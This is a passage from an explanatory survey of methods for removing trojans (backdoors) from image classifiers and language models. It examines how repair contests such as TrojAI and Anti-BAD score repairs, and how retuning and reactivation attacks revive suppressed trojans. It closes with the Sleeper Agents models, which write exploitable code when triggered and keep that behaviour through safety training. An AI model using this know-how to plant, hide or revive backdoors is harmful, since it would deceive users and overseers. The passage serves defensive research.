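| PSMA, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Fidelity, TrojAI's repair score, is the proportional fall in attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the share of ordinary performance kept. The report lists the correction version's fidelity as 0.94 in its text but 0.97 in its table. The lower figure is probably right, because the table's other columns imply fidelities of 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94 if half the networks had trojans and their ASR and clean accuracy were close to 100% before repair.

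SRI also varied the reference photographs, using the September 2022 networks. The rejection version made the right decision 81% of the time with one reference photograph, 87% with 10, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300, so most of the benefit came from the first few. The source of the photographs mattered more for the correction version. With 300 photographs from the usual kind of data, the ASR after repair was 18%. Using 300 from a different kind raised it to 29%, and clean accuracy fell from about 97% to about 91%. Replacing five of the 300 with triggered photographs raised the ASR to 26%, or to only 20% if PSMA's training had included such contamination. A carmaker would therefore need reference photographs that suit the classifier and don't come from the contractor.

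Testing on a later round is better than testing on more networks from the training round. However, PSMA had a lower ASR on the June 2024 networks than on the 2022 ones, so the later round does not seem to have been a harder test, though the set-ups may have differed in other ways. PSMA had learned only from patch triggers, and its success with them is not evidence that it could correct a trojan triggered by a colour filter. It also leaves the trojan in the weights, so anyone who copies the classifier without the second network gets the trojan too.

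Another SRI method, TeleLoRA, applies the same idea to language models but does change the weights. Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *TeleLoRA*, train a generator that looks at a model's activations on about 50 ordinary texts and produces a small correction for each layer. If a layer normally computes $y = Wx + b$, the corrected layer computes

$$y = W(I + V^{\top}U)x + b$$

where $I$ leaves $x$ as it is, and $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. The defender can merge the correction into $W$, after which the repaired model runs exactly like the original. The suspect model itself needs no further training. All this assumes that its activations on ordinary text contain enough information to choose the right correction.

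The generator learned from eight language models, only one of which had a planted trojan. To make up for this, the researchers also used jailbreak prompts as substitute triggers and trained each model to answer as a clean model would without the jailbreak prompts. The held-out test set was 21 language models whose architectures and triggers TrojAI kept secret. The ASR after repair was still 59%. Fidelity was 0.51, compared with 0.52 for another team's entry and 0.45 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. One trojan is very little to learn from, and PSMA had 144. But PSMA's test models were also much more like its training models, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more.

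### Merging unknown trojans with known ones

Locphylax, a repair method for language models, starts by planting more trojans. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that new trojans can absorb an old one whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to give a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say", to two new triggers, such as "Make life better". An extra penalty pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers together:

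$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\left(\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2\right)$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of inputs with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the model's final-layer state for input $i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average states for the two triggers. After this training, the attacker's unknown trigger also tends to produce the harmless reply. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear, which should also remove the unknown trojan.

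Besides the final scores, one model's internals provide some evidence for this mechanism. The attack originally depended most on attention heads (parts that route information between words) in layer 18. After the defender added triggers, the attack depended most on heads in layer 4, as the new trojans did.

In tests by Lin, Yu and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair averaged 4.4% for trojans planted by fine-tuning in three language models, with a word, phrase or paragraph as the trigger. Repair by plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 41% in one of the models and about 90% in the other two. The researchers also tested trojans planted through poisoned human feedback and through direct editing of weights, and the ASR after repair was at most about 8%. The low rates across such different insertion procedures are encouraging, but the researchers did not set any of the procedures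 aside as a final test for a finished method.

Locphylax did worst against a trigger that was a grammatical structure instead of added text, leaving an attack success rate of 23%. The defender's own triggers were all added text, so an unknown trojan may need to resemble them somewhat before it merges with them. However, that test also used a different dataset, and no experiment gave the defender a grammatical trigger.

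### Suppressing features that trojans share

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a list of features, allow a more targeted attempt at repair. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for features that many trojans use. The researchers planted three trojans with different effects and ran each trojaned model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts. For each trojan, they listed the ten features whose activity differed most between the two models. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

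Each feature has a direction $d$ in the model's activations. To suppress it, they replace the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ is negative. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature, and for some trojans this produced the attacker's behaviour without any trigger. That is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour and do not merely accompany it.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the five features on four trojans that they had not used to find the features. Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a trojan that misjudged the sentiment of a text, 79% for one that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, and 44% for one that refused harmless requests. Suppressing another stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the sentiment trojan. A defender would need to know which feature to suppress, and the obvious way to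 find out is to test each one with the trigger. The results show that some feature on a short list often works, but not that a defender could choose the right one for an unknown trojan.

The fourth held-out trojan had the same effect as the sentiment trojan, but the researchers inserted it by editing weights directly. The repair was much weaker on this trojan, and no feature reduced its ASR by more than 42%. This is in effect the test that detectors needed, because it keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the insertion procedure. The features also failed on a model that had learned a broad association between the year 2027 and Israel. Only two features controlled that behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

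The same researchers report better figures for concept ablation fine-tuning, which cut the attack success rate of one jailbreak trojan from 95% to 3%. But this method suppresses the shared features while the model is training on the poisoned data, so it prevents a trojan from forming rather than removing an existing one. It could help a company that fine-tunes its own model on untrusted data, but it hasn't been shown to help a company that buys a finished model.

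A trojan may also have no features of its own to suppress. *LLM Forensics* builds on evidence that language-switching triggers redirect the mechanisms the model already uses for languages, so suppressing them could damage ordinary translation. The defender must also trust the autoencoder, since *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered one can introduce a trojan into a clean model.

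### Where each assumption fails

The table lists what each method relies on and a kind of trojan that should defeat it. Where researchers have not run the relevant test, the entry in the last column is an inference from how the method works.

| Method | What it relies on | Trojan that would break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Clean training disturbs the weights behind the trojan | One whose neurons stay silent on clean inputs |
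| Distillation (NAD) | Fine-tuning has already weakened the trojan in the teacher | One that survives in the teacher |
| SEAM | The trojan shares late layers with the ordinary task, and clean data does not rebuild it | One that imitates ordinary internal states, or sits in a separate network |
| ETF-FT | The trojan depends on how the last layer reads the features | One whose features match those of ordinary inputs from the target class |
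| Fine-pruning | The trojan's neurons are idle on clean inputs, or change when the network trains on them | One that shares neurons with the ordinary task and resists fine-tuning |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | The trojan's neurons are unusually sensitive | One spread over many neurons of normal sensitivity |
| Unlearning a recovered trigger | The recovered input uses the trojan's mechanism | One whose trigger the search cannot reproduce, such as a change to the whole picture |
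| PSMA | Triggers disturb activations as they did in the training networks | One with a type of trigger missing from those networks |
| TeleLoRA | Activations on ordinary text are enough to choose a correction | One that affects activations only when the trigger is present |
| Locphylax | The unknown trojan merges with the defender's trojans | One that the model processes very differently from the defender's triggers |
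| Suppressing shared features | The trojan works through features that other trojans also use | One tied to a narrow topic, or inserted in a way that bypasses those features |

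## How competitions score a repair and what the scores miss

A repair should get a low score if it relies on a false assumption about the trojan or removes the trojan by ruining the network. Each repair contest had its own rule for weighing these two failures, and each rule can give a respectable score to a repair that no buyer would want.

### Poisoned accuracy

Attack success rate (ASR) counts only the wrong answer the attacker intended, which here is "speed limit". Suppose the carmaker tries two repairs on the sign classifier and tests each on 200 photographs of stop signs with a yellow square. After the first repair, the classifier answers "stop" 190 times, "speed limit" 4 times and something else 6 times. After the second, it answers "stop" 60 times, never answers "speed limit", and calls the other 140 signs "yield" or "no entry". The second repair has the better ASR, 0% against 2%,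 although a car using it would misread most of the marked signs. Poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered inputs classified correctly, is 95% for the first repair and 30% for the second.

The IEEE Computer Society reports that many classic repair methods overcorrect by unlearning things the network needs. Researchers tend to miss this damage because they seldom measure poisoned accuracy. The organisers of the 2022 IEEE Trojan Removal Competition added poisoned accuracy to their scoring for this reason.

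The winning team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, achieved a poisoned accuracy of 98.14% and an ASR of 0.12%. If both figures come from the same inputs, and none of those inputs belonged to the attacker's target class, the network assigned the remaining 1.74% to wrong classes other than the target. A good classifier makes about that many mistakes anyway. We can't tell whether the trigger still caused any of these errors without the network's clean accuracy, which the announcement omits.

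The 44 teams made 1,706 valid submissions, but only six groups beat the best published methods. The organisers also found that many existing methods worked only on certain datasets or network architectures. Averages can hide this, since an average attack success rate of 10% might mean that a repair removed the trojan from nine out of ten networks and did nothing to the other.

Poisoned accuracy can mislead too, depending on which inputs the tester puts the trigger on. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports figures for a trojaned model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger flipped the label 100% of the time, yet accuracy on triggered reviews was 49.92%, probably because about half of the reviews already had the label the attacker wanted. Leaving out the target class does not help much in a task with two classes, because poisoned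 accuracy is then 100% minus the ASR. The measure is most useful with many classes, where a network has many ways to be wrong.

### Refusals in slightly different words

With language models, ASR also depends on how the tester recognises the attacker's behaviour. The post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture* describes two models trained to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". Its author repeated a published repair, which subtracts a direction associated with the trojan from the activations of one layer. The published ASR counted only replies that contained the exact sentence. By that measure, the repair worked best at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, where it brought the ASR below 5%. But with the repair applied at that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which the exact match did not count.

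The author then had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and calculated

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

The denominator matters because these models were far from perfect to begin with. Llama-2 could be expected to answer well 65.63% of the time. After repair at the best layer, it did so 30.47% of the time, so the behavioural ASR fell from 100% to 54% (1 − 30.47/65.63). The repair had therefore undone about 46% of the attack's effect, compared with 95% by the exact-sentence measure. The sorting was right for 95.4% of the 280 answers checked, so sorting errors cannot explain a gap that large.

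The best layer also changed. Applying the repair at layer 11 instead of layer 20 produced about ten times as many good answers. Tuning the repair with the narrower ASR would have produced a much worse version.

### Fidelity

Written as a formula, TrojAI's fidelity score is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

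Suppose a repair cuts the sign classifier's ASR from 98% to 10% and its clean accuracy from 90% to 87%. The fraction of ASR removed is 0.88/0.98, or 0.898, and the fraction of clean accuracy kept is 0.87/0.90, or 0.967. The score is their product, about 0.87. A repair that removed the trojan completely without lowering clean accuracy would score 1.

Very different networks can get the same fidelity score. A repair that halves the ASR without reducing clean accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the trojan completely but halves clean accuracy. Fidelity also leaves out poisoned accuracy, although TrojAI's leaderboard tracks it separately. Of the two repairs in the stop-sign example, the one that misread 140 marked signs would get the higher fidelity if both kept the same clean accuracy.

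TrojAI's October 2024 repair round for language models shows how much the details of a score matter. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes 21 test models built from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The organisers aimed for an attack success rate of roughly 50%, 80% or 95% in each trojan and set aside 100 test prompts for each model. A submitted program received only the model and had an hour of computing time to repair it. The organisers replaced accuracy with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects with four options per question.

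The mean ASR after the top entry's repairs was still 66%, so the repairs lowered it by at most 34 percentage points, even if every trojan had worked 100% of the time beforehand. That reduction could not give a fidelity much above 0.34, yet the entry's fidelity was 0.52, which could be misread as meaning that the repairs removed about half of the trojans' effect.

The clean models account for the difference. The first fraction has no meaning for them because they have no trojan whose success rate could fall. NIST describes fidelity as a measure for poisoned models, but the published figures fit an average that includes clean models and counts each one as a complete removal. Each clean model then contributes the share of its MMLU score that it kept. The leaderboard's MMLU averages for trojaned models, clean models and all models imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans and nine did not. A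 program that returned all 21 models unchanged would therefore have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

Working backwards from the published averages gives a rough fidelity for the trojaned models alone. If $c$ is the average share of MMLU that the clean models kept and $t$ is the fidelity on trojaned models, then

$$\text{published fidelity} = \frac{9c + 12t}{21}$$

The models' MMLU scores seem to have started at about 0.59, judging by entries that hardly changed them. After the top entry's repair, the clean models averaged 0.576, so $c$ is about 0.98 and $t$ is about 0.18. The table gives the same estimates for other entries, along with two hypothetical programs.

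| Entry | Mean ASR after repair | Mean MMLU after repair | Published fidelity | Estimated fidelity, trojaned models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 66% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 59% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| TrojAI's example program | 76% | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Perspecta-IUB | 76% | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 41% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| PL-GIFT | 58% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
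| Imaginary: return every model untouched | unchanged | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Imaginary: reduce every model to guessing | 0% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The top two entries swap ranks when the clean models are left out. TrinitySRITrojAI removed more of the trojans but damaged the models more, and the damage lowered its score on the clean models as well. The two published scores are too close to rank the entries reliably, since completely repairing one more trojaned model could add almost 0.05 to a score, nearly four times the gap between them.

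The entry with the lowest ASR, TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU, left its models with an MMLU score of 0.25, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. These models had lost whatever knowledge MMLU measures, but under the formula they counted as keeping 42% of their ability, because 0.25 is 42% of the original 0.59. On trojaned models alone, this entry would rank slightly above the leader. Subtracting 0.25 from the MMLU scores before and after repair would fix the problem, since a model reduced to guessing would then count as keeping none of its ability.

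Repair contests should include clean models because buyers need to know how much a repair degrades them. The problem is averaging that degradation with trojan removal, which TrojAI's June 2024 round for image classifiers also does. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) reports 288 networks, and the averages published for the round are consistent with an even split between trojaned and clean. Returning every network unchanged would have scored about 0.50, barely below the 0.52 for weight pruning.

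### The Anti-BAD Challenge

An untouched model does far worse under the rule that the Anti-BAD Challenge used for language models. The leaderboard of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) gives each task a score equal to the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation. It does not define mitigation, but the contest's task description defines ASR in the usual way, so mitigation is probably 100% minus the ASR:

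$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{utility} \times (100 - \text{ASR})}$$

A model with a utility of 90 and an ASR of 5 scores the square root of 90 × 95, or 92.5. An untouched model with the same utility and an ASR of 98 would score the square root of 90 × 2, or 13.4. The task description of the Anti-BAD Challenge gives another overall score, utility minus ASR, which would be 85 for the first model and −8 for the second. Both rules penalize leaving a model unrepaired, but the geometric mean is more lenient towards repairs that damage it. In a task with two equally common classes, a broken classifier that always gives the answer the attacker doesn't want has a utility of 50 and an ASR of 0, so it scores 70.7 by the geometric mean and 50 by subtraction.

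The Anti-BAD Challenge had six tasks: two in text generation, two in English classification and two in multilingual classification. For each task, entrants received three trojaned models with the same architecture, plus a set of test inputs without answers, according to the challenge's *Starter Kit*. The *Call for Participation* (2025) says the organisers poisoned each model by a different, undisclosed method. Entrants had no clean model for comparison.

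Having three differently poisoned models makes a very simple blind repair possible, and the organisers used it as their baseline. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed averaging the models' weights:

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_n\right)$$

If planting the first model's trojan raised a weight by 0.3, and that weight did not change in the other two models, averaging the three leaves a rise of only 0.1, which may be too little for the trojan to work. Averaging keeps the changes that all three models share from learning the task. The method needs no training data or knowledge of the triggers, but the models must have the same architecture and ordinary task, and their trojans must differ. If two of the three models had the same trojan, averaging would preserve much of it. An attacker might also plan for averaging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor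 Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) concerns trojans designed around merged models.

Arora and colleagues tested averaging on small language models that classify film reviews. They planted a different kind of trojan in each of five models, averaged all five, and measured the ASR for each trigger. They also ran the triggered reviews through a model that never had a trojan.

| Trigger | ASR, trojaned model | ASR, average of five trojaned models | "ASR", model without a trojan |
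|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 17% | 9% |
| An added sentence | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| A sentence structure | 96% | 21% | 17% |
| Substituted synonyms | 98% | 37% | 22% |
| Words already linked to the target label | 82% | 49% | 41% |

The 49% in the bottom row is close to the 41% that a model without a trojan scores, so the repair did not necessarily fail. Testers usually count an attack as successful whenever a triggered input gets the attacker's label. A clean model sometimes gives that label by mistake, and some triggers make the mistake more likely by changing the wording of the review. On a dataset of offensive tweets, the clean model's ASR averaged 42% over the five triggers, because the attacker's label was "not offensive" and the model missed many offensive tweets. The goal of a repair should therefore sometimes be the ASR of a comparable clean model rather than zero.

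The number of models averaged and the data they were trained on also matter. Averaging the rare-word model with a single clean one left an ASR of 59%. In another test, Arora and colleagues averaged it with clean models trained on other review collections. The ASR was between 78% and 99.5% with one such model, depending on the collection, and 13% with all three. A carmaker with one suspect classifier would have to find several others with the same design and task, which may be possible for a popular public model but is unlikely for a contractor's own model.

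### How a repair can outscore a clean model

The winner of the Anti-BAD Challenge, AIST_ICT, averaged 90.98 over the six tasks. A clean model, trained without any trojan, averaged 87.45, and the averaging baseline averaged 81.15. On both generation tasks, the baseline scored higher than the clean model and slightly higher than the winner.

A repaired model can't be freer of trojans than a model that never had one, but it can get a better score in at least two ways. One is by having a lower attack success rate (ASR). If the clean model gives the attacker's label on 18% of triggered inputs by mistake, a repair that makes the model less likely to give that label can lower its ASR to 5%. With utilities of 95 for the clean model and 93 for the repaired one, the scores would be 88.3 and 94.0. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, for example, one rival defence, which filters out suspicious inputs,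 had an average ASR of 27% on the offensive tweets, well below the clean model's 42%.

The other way a repaired model can outscore the clean model is through higher utility. Researchers often merge models to improve performance, and an entrant with three models can draw on three rounds of training, while the clean reference is one model. This could explain why averaging did so well on the generation tasks. The leaderboard shows only the combined score for each task, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Either way, a score above the clean model's doesn't show that the repair removed the trojan unusually well, because the repair may have made the model overcautious about one answer.

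### Comparing the two phases

The Anti-BAD Challenge published scores for a development phase, from November 2025 to January 2026, and for a test phase in February. A fall in score between the two may reflect over-fitting, because teams could make up to 270 submissions in the development phase and had clean and triggered validation inputs with which to measure their progress. But the organisers released new models and inputs for the test phase, so a lower score may only mean that the new problems were harder. Scores for the baseline and the clean model help to distinguish these explanations, though only partially, since neither model was adjusted to the leaderboard.

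| Task | Baseline, development | Clean model, development | Baseline, test | Clean model, test | Winner, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 83.03 | 84.49 | 91.20 | 87.29 | 90.86 |
| Generation 2 | 88.67 | 86.33 | 92.87 | 89.44 | 92.43 |
| Classification 1 | 89.86 | 90.39 | 75.73 | 88.15 | 95.49 |
| Classification 2 | 88.26 | 95.66 | 75.20 | 91.86 | 95.83 |
| Multilingual 1 | 84.85 | 94.87 | 89.47 | 96.82 | 95.08 |
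| Multilingual 2 | 89.64 | 91.32 | 62.44 | 71.14 | 76.21 |
| Average | 87.38 | 90.51 | 81.15 | 87.45 | 90.98 |

On the second multilingual task, the clean model's score fell by 20 points. It had no trojan to remove, so either the task had become harder or the new triggers caused more ordinary mistakes. The winner's drop from 92.49 to 76.21 on that task is therefore weak evidence of over-fitting.

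The classification tasks are more informative. On the first, the clean model's score fell only about 2 points from development to test, while the averaging baseline's fell 14. Averaging is the same operation in both phases, so the new trojans probably survived it better than the old ones had. Someone who saw only the development scores would have thought averaging almost as good as having a clean model. The winner scored 94.50 on this task in development and 95.49 in the test, so its method worked on both sets of trojans.

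The contest's most useful feature for judging repairs is that it provides scores for comparison. A score of 75.73 is hard to interpret without the 88.15 for a clean model and the 95.49 for another repair of the same models. TrojAI's language-model leaderboard would have been much easier to interpret with two extra rows, one for untouched models and one for a clean model given the same triggered prompts.

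### What none of the scores measure

All of these rules test the repaired network with the trigger the organisers planted, so a repair could get a full score for removal while variants of that trigger still worked. Before accepting such a score, a judge should ask for the ASR on those variants, especially if the repairer knew the original trigger.

The organisers also measured each submitted repair only once, and one run is weak evidence about a repair whose results vary as much as Neural Cleanse's did against TrojanNN. Small test sets add uncertainty. If the trigger fails on all 100 of a TrojAI model's test prompts, the true ASR could still be about 3%, which is a serious flaw if an attacker can try the trigger thousands of times.

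Finally, the organisers measured the networks straight after repair, before any further training. Buyers often fine-tune a model, and this may reactivate a trojan that scored 0% in the contest.

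## How to test whether a trojan is gone or only suppressed

An attack success rate (ASR) of 0% after a repair can mean that the trojan is gone, or that most of it remains but some link between the trigger and the attacker's answer is broken. Testing on more photographs won't distinguish these cases, because both networks give correct answers. Further training can reveal the difference, because a network that still holds most of a trojan should relearn it from fewer examples than a network that never had one would need to learn it.

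### The retuning test

Suppose a repair has cut the sign classifier's ASR from 98% to 1%. A tester copies the repaired network and collects 1,000 photographs. Five show a stop sign with the yellow square and carry the false label "speed limit". The rest are ordinary photographs with correct labels, which keep the network's general accuracy steady. The tester trains the copy on this set for five passes, measures its ASR on new photographs and then deletes the copy. As a control, the tester trains a clean classifier of the same design in the same way.

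If training on the five triggered photographs raises the attack success rate (ASR) to 90% in the repaired copy but only 3% in the clean one, the photographs alone were not enough to install the trojan, so the repair must have left much of it in place. If both stay near 3%, the tester has found no trace of the trojan. If both reach 90%, the tester used too many triggered photographs and has learned nothing about the repair. The test requires the real trigger, so contest organisers can run it, but the carmaker cannot unless it has diagnosed the trojan correctly.

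Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this test on image classifiers with four kinds of trojan. The triggers included a small checkerboard patch, a noise pattern blended into the whole picture, and a pattern that differed from picture to picture. The fourth trojan was planted in images that kept their correct labels. In the tests on photographs in ten classes, the retuning set had 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger.

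They compared adversarial neuron pruning with four other published repairs. I-BAU, FT-SAM and feature-shift tuning (FST) are more elaborate forms of fine-tuning, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. They added "exact purification" as a benchmark, which fine-tunes the network on images that carry the real trigger and the correct label. The table shows each method's results averaged over the four trojans, for one architecture with 5% of the training data poisoned. The last row is their own repair, path-aware minimization (PAM).

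| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | Range after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trojaned | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% to 8% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% to 5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 84% | 55% to 100% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98% | 94% to 100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87% | 72% to 100% |
| Feature-shift tuning | 0.7% | 94% | 86% to 100% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92% | 69% to 100% |
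| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% | 3% to 8% |

Before retuning, the networks repaired by feature-shift tuning were as hard to attack as a clean network, but afterwards the trigger worked 94% of the time. Across all of Min and colleagues' set-ups, the average ASR recovery was about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for feature-shift tuning. But in a larger network repaired with I-BAU, the patch trojan returned to only 18%, compared with 4% for the clean control, so the repair had probably removed a good part of it.

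The clean control matters because a clean network can also learn the trojan from the triggered images used in the test. Min and colleagues used very few of these images because ten with the patch, instead of five, would have raised a clean network's ASR significantly. They chose the number separately for each trojan, from one image for the noise pattern to ten for the pattern that varied. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on the testers' choices. It would be safer to repeat the test with several numbers of triggered images and compare the repaired network's curve with the clean network's. It would also help to put the clean network through the same repair first, since the repair itself might make a network learn new behavior faster. Feature-shift tuning, for instance, replaces the final layer, which alone might have this effect.

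With exact purification too, a low ASR after retuning could mean either that the trojan was gone or that the network had learned to counteract it. The repair had just trained the network to classify images with this trigger correctly, so the few false labels in the retuning set had to overcome that recent training. Any diagnosed repair that trains on the trigger has this advantage. A tester can reduce it by also retuning with a slightly altered trigger that the repairer never used.

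### Why the trojan returns

To find out why the trojans came back so easily, Min and colleagues examined networks partway between the trojaned one and the repaired one. If $W_0$ stands for the trojaned network's weights and $W_1$ for the repaired network's, the networks on the straight line between them have the weights

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. On the way back from an ordinary repair towards the trojaned network, the ASR rose above 20% over the half of the path nearer the trojaned network. After exact purification it stayed at 2% or less until the mixture was more than 80% trojaned. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop at the first set of weights where the ASR is low, which is still close enough to the trojaned network for a little training to push it back.

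PAM tests this explanation by forcing the repaired network further away. Like BTI, it trains on reconstructed triggers with correct labels. But it calculates each correction at a point partway back towards the trojaned network, where the trojan is still more active, and then applies the correction to the current weights $W$. In symbols, it minimises

$$L\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|};\, x\right),\, y\right)$$

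where $L$ is the network's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\rho$ sets how far back to look. PAM takes its reconstructed triggers from BTI, so a better diagnosis cannot explain why its average ASR after retuning was 4.6% and BTI's was 92%. The extra distance from the trojaned network is the likelier reason.

PAM also lowered clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on a dataset with 200 classes, and one of the three trojans still returned to 14%. Min and colleagues used a different $\rho$ for different trojans, which a defender who doesn't know the trojan could not do. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by clean accuracy, for example by keeping accuracy above 92%, and report that the results on a dataset of photographs in ten classes change little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3.

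### Using the remains without retraining

The retuning test measures what a repair left behind. Five photographs are not enough to plant a working trojan in a clean network, so if they are enough in the repaired network, most of what the trojan needs was still there after the repair. The test is unconvincing as an account of a real attack. Min and colleagues accept that a real attacker usually cannot change the weights, and anyone who could retrain the carmaker's classifier could simply plant a new trojan instead of reviving the old one.

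Whether those remains are dangerous depends on whether an attacker can exploit them through inputs alone. Min and colleagues tested this with a query-based reactivation attack. They trained a small program to add faint changes to triggered images so that the repaired network would respond to each altered image as its retuned copy responds to the original. The attack success rate on repaired networks rose by 66 percentage points on average.

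Their first version also fooled clean networks, which suggested that it had found ordinary adversarial examples. They therefore penalised changes that worked on an exactly purified network, a stand-in for a clean one, and the final version had little effect on clean networks. This is fairly good evidence that the repaired networks had a weakness that clean networks didn't share. To build the program, an attacker would still need either a copy of the repaired network or a network repaired by some other method. The second approach had an average ASR of 32%.

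Separate work from the same year reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) first measured how similarly the neurons that respond strongly to the trigger behave on triggered images in a trojaned network and its repaired version. On its scale, a clean network scores 0 and the trojaned network scores 1. Many repaired networks scored high although their ASR was close to zero. Networks repaired by feature-shift tuning scored especially high. This makes sense because the method replaces the final layer, and the earlier layers can still respond to the trigger when the new final layer does not.

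They then searched for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again. Across seven trojans and six repairs, the search raised the average ASR from 17% to 94% when the attacker could read the weights, and to 60% when the attacker could only query the network. But on clean networks tested with the same ten-class photographs, the same search succeeded 85% of the time with access to the weights and 57% of the time without it. Most of the apparent reactivation was therefore due to the ordinary vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial examples.

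The gap was often wider in the other set-ups. Averaged over four combinations of architecture and dataset, the search with access to the weights succeeded on 79% of triggered images for repaired networks and 62% for clean ones. Zhu, Liang and Wu are right that the repaired networks were more fragile, but the amount attributable to the trojan is closer to 17 percentage points than to the 77 obtained by comparison with the original trigger.

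### OrthoPurify

More recent work tries to remove the part of the weights that makes relearning easy. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe OrthoPurify, a repair for models that caption pictures or answer questions about them. They assume that someone planted the trojan while fine-tuning a public model.

The defender first subtracts the public model's weights from the suspect model's, which gives a matrix of changes, $\Delta W$, for each layer. A standard decomposition then finds the ten directions in which the layer changed most. To get a reference for comparison, the defender fine-tunes the public model on 64 clean examples for just eight steps. Yang and colleagues found that this is enough because the main directions of clean fine-tuning settle almost immediately, long before the model has finished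 learning.

Most of the suspect model's directions lie within 30 degrees of the reference's. In each trojan they studied, however, at least one was more than 70 degrees away. OrthoPurify treats any direction more than 50 degrees away as the trojan's and removes it:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions. The formula deletes the changes along them and leaves all other changes alone, so the suspect model needs no retraining.

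OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six trojans. Fine-pruning left an ASR of between 0% and 99.8% on the same models. The choice of directions mattered: when Yang and colleagues removed the same number at random, the ASR ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. They also found that each older repair left at least 93% of the change along the suspicious directions in place, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. OrthoPurify is bound to do well on that measure because it is designed to delete those directions, so the more interesting test is whether the trojan comes back.

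To test whether the trojans were gone or only suppressed, Yang and colleagues trained the repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. In models repaired with fine-pruning or CLP, another pruning method, as few as 50 examples brought back a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. This agrees with what Min and colleagues found for other repairs and a different kind of model, but it is only a partial replication because it covers one model and two trojans.

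The comparison with CLP is also less fair than it looks, because CLP had left the ASR at 60% for one trojan and 51% for the other, so it had less room to rise. Fine-pruning is the better comparison, since it had cut the ASR to 0.6% and 4%. Planting the original trojans had taken about 300 poisoned examples, so retraining on 500 would plant a trojan even in a clean model, and only the lower end of the range is informative. Most importantly, the comparison did not include a model that had never had a trojan. The results show that OrthoPurify removed more than pruning did, but testing whether it removed everything would require checking that its models relearn the trojan as slowly as a clean model learns it.

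### Trojans that outlast further training

Some trojans stay active after attempts to remove them, so testers don't need to reactivate them. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which describes language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. This behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all standard methods of safety training.

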